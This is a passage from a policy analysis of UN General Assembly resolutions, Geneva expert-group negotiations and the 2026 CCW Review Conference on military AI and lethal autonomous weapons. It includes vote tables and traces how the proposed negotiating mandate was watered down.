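The Assembly responded on 1 December 2025 with resolution 80/58, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored and another 66 states co-sponsored. The resolution notes the report and invites states to take the conclusions into account. It also provides for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, followed by a factual summary.

The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Opposition had grown from two states to five in a year. The opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China and India neither opposed it nor abstained, and Pakistan and Singapore were among the co-sponsors.

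The United States had been an original sponsor of resolution 79/239, so its vote against the follow-up was a reversal. Israel, which wrote in its 2025 reply that it had voted for the earlier resolution, also changed sides. Both governments also hardened their position on the LAWS resolution of the same day. Bruun and colleagues think the change of US administration and rising geopolitical tension are among the likely reasons for that shift, and the same factors may well explain the reversals on the follow-up to 79/239.

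### The Geneva exchanges

The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. They were open to all UN members and observers, international organisations, the Red Cross, researchers, campaigners and companies. On the last day, the campaign group Privacy International published its recommendations to the meeting in *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* (2026). Human rights had been a secondary subject in the CCW talks because those talks deal mainly with the law of armed conflict. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) regard the recent UN discussions as a new forum on global governance and norms for military AI.

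Bruun and colleagues suggest that states chose Geneva to use the expertise built up there during a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, and that the same diplomats could avoid duplicating work on the two subjects. However, every state has a mission in New York, and some have none in Geneva. This matters because Guterres had asked for meaningful participation by all, and only one African government had replied in time for the report.

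### How far this falls short

The exchanges were dedicated to military AI and formally open to everyone, so they met two of the conditions in paragraph 66, but three days of talks are hard to call a process. Resolution 80/58 asked participants to share perspectives on the Secretary-General's conclusions. It did not create a standing body or authorise negotiations, and any further round needs a new mandate. An open-ended working group of the kind Singapore had in mind would have been much closer to a process.

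On a literal reading, the Assembly still did what Guterres asked, because he had requested only steps "with a view to" a process. Bruun and colleagues take this view and describe the exchanges as a step towards the process he recommended.

There are good reasons to move slowly towards negotiations. The United Kingdom wrote that collective understanding of military AI "remains low" and that states lack agreed terms. A rule that suits a targeting system could be pointless for a program that orders spare parts. Japan feared that singling out particular technologies would discourage civilian research. Bruun and colleagues infer from the smaller number of replies that governments have less developed positions on military AI than on autonomous weapons, though the deadline was also shorter. France considered it "absolutely essential" that the states that build and use these systems take an active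 part. They are unlikely to do so if others hurry them into negotiations.

These arguments justify delaying binding rules more than they justify so little discussion. States that lack common terms need more meetings to agree on them. India observed that armed forces are already rapidly integrating AI into their doctrines and operations, so military practices will become established while diplomats are still defining the subject. Caution also failed to keep the support of the United States, which has the most powerful military and voted against a resolution that asked for only three days of talks.

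## What became of the 2024 report's recommendations in New York and Geneva

The General Assembly soon held the informal consultations that Guterres had suggested in 2024, and the GGE finished its mandate two years later. But states never opened negotiations on the treaty he wanted them to conclude by 2026. In November 2026 the CCW parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and did not decide whether it will be binding.

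### Consultations in New York

Guterres had hoped that states would use the Summit of the Future, in September 2024, to build momentum. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, listed the pact that states adopted there and Guterres's report among several appeals to the group to finish quickly. But the CCW parties had already asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible when they set its mandate in November 2023, before the Assembly commissioned the report (United Nations, 2025). The group would almost certainly have had the same timetable without Guterres's recommendation.

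The report influenced resolution 79/62 more directly. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 2 December 2024, noting the report "with appreciation" and inviting the CCW parties to take it into account in the GGE. The Assembly also convened two days of open consultations in New York to consider the report, as Guterres had suggested in paragraph 92.

The Assembly mentioned the treaty only in the preamble, where it noted the Secretary-General's "repeated calls" to "urgently conclude" negotiations. It did not endorse those calls, and it omitted his deadline. The Assembly was also selective in describing the replies. It found a "broadly shared view" that states should address the concerns urgently, "in particular through" the GGE. It did not mention support for a binding instrument, although Stop Killer Robots had counted more submissions that favoured negotiating one than submissions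 that considered the CCW the right forum.

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch counted officials from 96 countries, about half the UN's membership. They discussed the replies in the report, including human rights, ethical and security questions that get less time in the GGE. The Assembly built the meeting around the report, though supporters of a treaty could have asked for a meeting without it. Of all Guterres's recommendations, this one most clearly changed what diplomats did.

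In den Bosch briefed the meeting on the Geneva talks. He said the group still had to decide when an operator has "intervened" in a weapon's use, though he thought merely taking it out of its box probably would not count. He also defended the slow pace, preferring a consensus "with everybody on board" to a "relatively quick fix" with little support among the main military states.

He invited other governments to join the convention, as Guterres had, but few did. The convention had 126 parties according to New Zealand's 2024 reply and 128 according to In den Bosch in May 2025. It still had 128 at the Review Conference.

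### Four votes and a change of side

The First Committee has voted on a LAWS resolution every year since 2023. The table gives the committee's votes because the plenary did not vote until December in any of the first three years.

| Year | Text | Main request | For, against, abstaining | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Resolution 78/241 | A report on states' views | 164, 5, 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
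| 2024 | Resolution 79/62 | Consultations on the report | 161, 3, 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | Resolution 80/57 | Completion of the GGE's text | 156, 5, 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | Draft resolution L.37 | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW | 163, 5, 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In resolution 80/57 the Assembly again noted Guterres's calls for treaty negotiations, but its own request was more modest. It asked the CCW parties to work towards completing the GGE's text "with a view to future negotiation", Stop Killer Robots reported.

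The 2026 draft went further. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the committee voted on 29 October to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Support rose even though the request was stronger, but an "instrument" can also be a set of voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count made midway through the Review Conference, is a better measure of support for a treaty. Its total of 98 is still large, though far below 163.

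The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. In 2023 it had objected to any "parallel process" outside Geneva, but that objection cannot explain the later votes, because the last two resolutions both direct the work to the CCW. It now seems to object to negotiations themselves. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia prefer open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. The change of administration probably contributed to the shift in votes, as Bruun and colleagues suggest.

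Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024, then joined the opponents. India stopped voting no after 2023, perhaps because later texts gave priority to the CCW, the forum India prefers.

### The draft text in Geneva

The GGE worked from a draft known as the "rolling text", which in den Bosch introduced in 2024 and revised between sessions. The text covered the definition of LAWS, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and accountability. Parts of it resemble proposals in the Secretary-General's report, such as limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate.

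Many of the same governments contributed to both the report and the group's text, so the resemblance does not show that the group used the report. In den Bosch explained the text's origins in September 2026 at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference. According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*), he mentioned states' proposals in 2024 and the group's earlier work, but not the report. Austria and Panama cited Guterres at that meeting, but they were referring to his renewed joint appeal with the president of the Red Cross.

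In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 the number had grown to more than 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Of these, 66 were CCW parties, just over half the membership.

The group also agreed on a working definition, after failing to do so for years. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. The final version requires only that the components be "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its human operator.

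In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that this change could widen the definition considerably. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated. Under the new wording, a sensor that might feed data to an autonomous weapon could count as part of the weapon, and states might have to review its legality. In den Bosch thought the two versions meant the same thing.

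He also gave the group his reading of "loss of life". According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. It therefore covers a weapon that can kill even if nobody dies, much as Pakistan had proposed in its 2024 reply. The definition excludes attacks on a specific group of targets that soldiers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. A drone that searches for any self-propelled gun would still count, because it selects which gun to attack.

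The states agreed on the rest of the text only after in den Bosch "stopped the clock" on Friday 4 September, which let them continue past the deadline and finish on Saturday, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. France regretted that the text did not limit a system's ability to alter its own mission. The May 2025 draft had required human judgment and control over such changes, and Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had wanted to ban systems that make such changes on their own.

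Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has. It also said the work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the result as less than the group had achieved in discussion, but enough to start negotiations.

The group asked the Review Conference to endorse its text, "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument, and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. It did not itself recommend negotiations.

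### Why some states resisted negotiations

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia repeated its 2024 position that there are no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions. It was willing to continue the GGE, but as a forum for discussion.

The United States said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It suggested a mandate of several years, more sessions, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law.

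India asked for further deliberation because the technology is still changing. It wanted to avoid the "stigmatization" of new technologies and rules that would impede legitimate research. It also said that states "inhabit different security realities".

The United States had some grounds for asking for more time, since the group had met formally for only 30 days in three years. But France was willing to negotiate even though it listed several of the same gaps, and Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve any of them. The technical work may take years, but that is not in itself a reason to do it before negotiations rather than during them.

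### The Seventh Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on LAWS, offered a slower timetable on 23 October. His draft mandate provided for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period.

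The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked its agenda. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal for a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account is detailed and shows how the wording weakened.

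| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
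| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) also names Russia among the states slowing the talks on Friday. The majority repeatedly gave up wording to keep Russia and the United States in the agreement.

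The verb "elaborate" is a smaller setback than it sounds. In 2019 the Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, in a resolution that Russia itself sponsored, and the result was a treaty. The United States had already used the phrase "the elaboration of an instrument" in September. The loss of "protocol" and of "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more. States could still adopt the result as a binding protocol, but only if a later CCW meeting agrees by consensus. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the uncertainty over whether the result will be binding to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

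Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). She also acknowledged that people could see it as either a success or a disappointment, given Guterres's hopes for a binding agreement that year. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already deploying the technology.

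ABC News also wrote that Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. This is a common mistake, since he had asked states to conclude the treaty by then. In den Bosch made a different mistake in New York, where he gave the target date as the end of 2025. A negotiating mandate in November 2026 would have met a deadline for starting talks, but no proposal before the conference could have met Guterres's deadline for concluding the treaty, since even the seven countries did not expect a draft until 2027.

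The report probably made little difference to this outcome. The GGE's mandate already required the group to report to the Review Conference, so the parties would have faced the same decision in 2026 anyway. None of the successive wordings that Løvold quotes refers to the Secretary-General's report.

### Whether to leave the CCW

Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published the day the conference ended, called for moving the issue to another forum. Løvold reached the same conclusion. The CCW's last protocol dates from 2003, and the consensus rule lets the states most opposed to a treaty block it. If the work in 2027 and 2028 follows the pattern of November 2026, the majority will again make concessions without obtaining binding rules.

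Governments dissatisfied with the CCW have worked outside it before, when willing states negotiated treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The main objection is that such a treaty would cover few of the weapons concerned. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States never joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would withdraw from the mine treaty.

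Opponents of new law are not the only ones who raise this objection. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks, saying that splitting them across several forums could deepen divisions. South Korea wanted all major states in the process and feared that separate efforts would weaken each other.

Comparing a treaty made elsewhere with a CCW protocol is misleading, however, if the same powers would block the protocol. The treaty would at least bind its members, and it could affect other states by making the weapons less acceptable. India's concern about stigma suggests that governments take this effect seriously. But the military powers would have less influence on the treaty's rules and less reason to follow them.

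A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would depend heavily on states such as France, Germany, Italy, Pakistan and the Philippines, which favoured a binding protocol within the CCW in 2024. If they joined, the treaty would cover some significant armed forces, but they may prefer to wait for the result in 2028. The committee vote of October 2026 is not evidence against this, because the 163 governments in favour were asking the CCW to negotiate.

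Panama raised Article 8 of the convention as a possible middle course. It lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. That would avoid a veto on starting negotiations, but Russia or the United States could still block the protocol itself if the conference kept to consensus.
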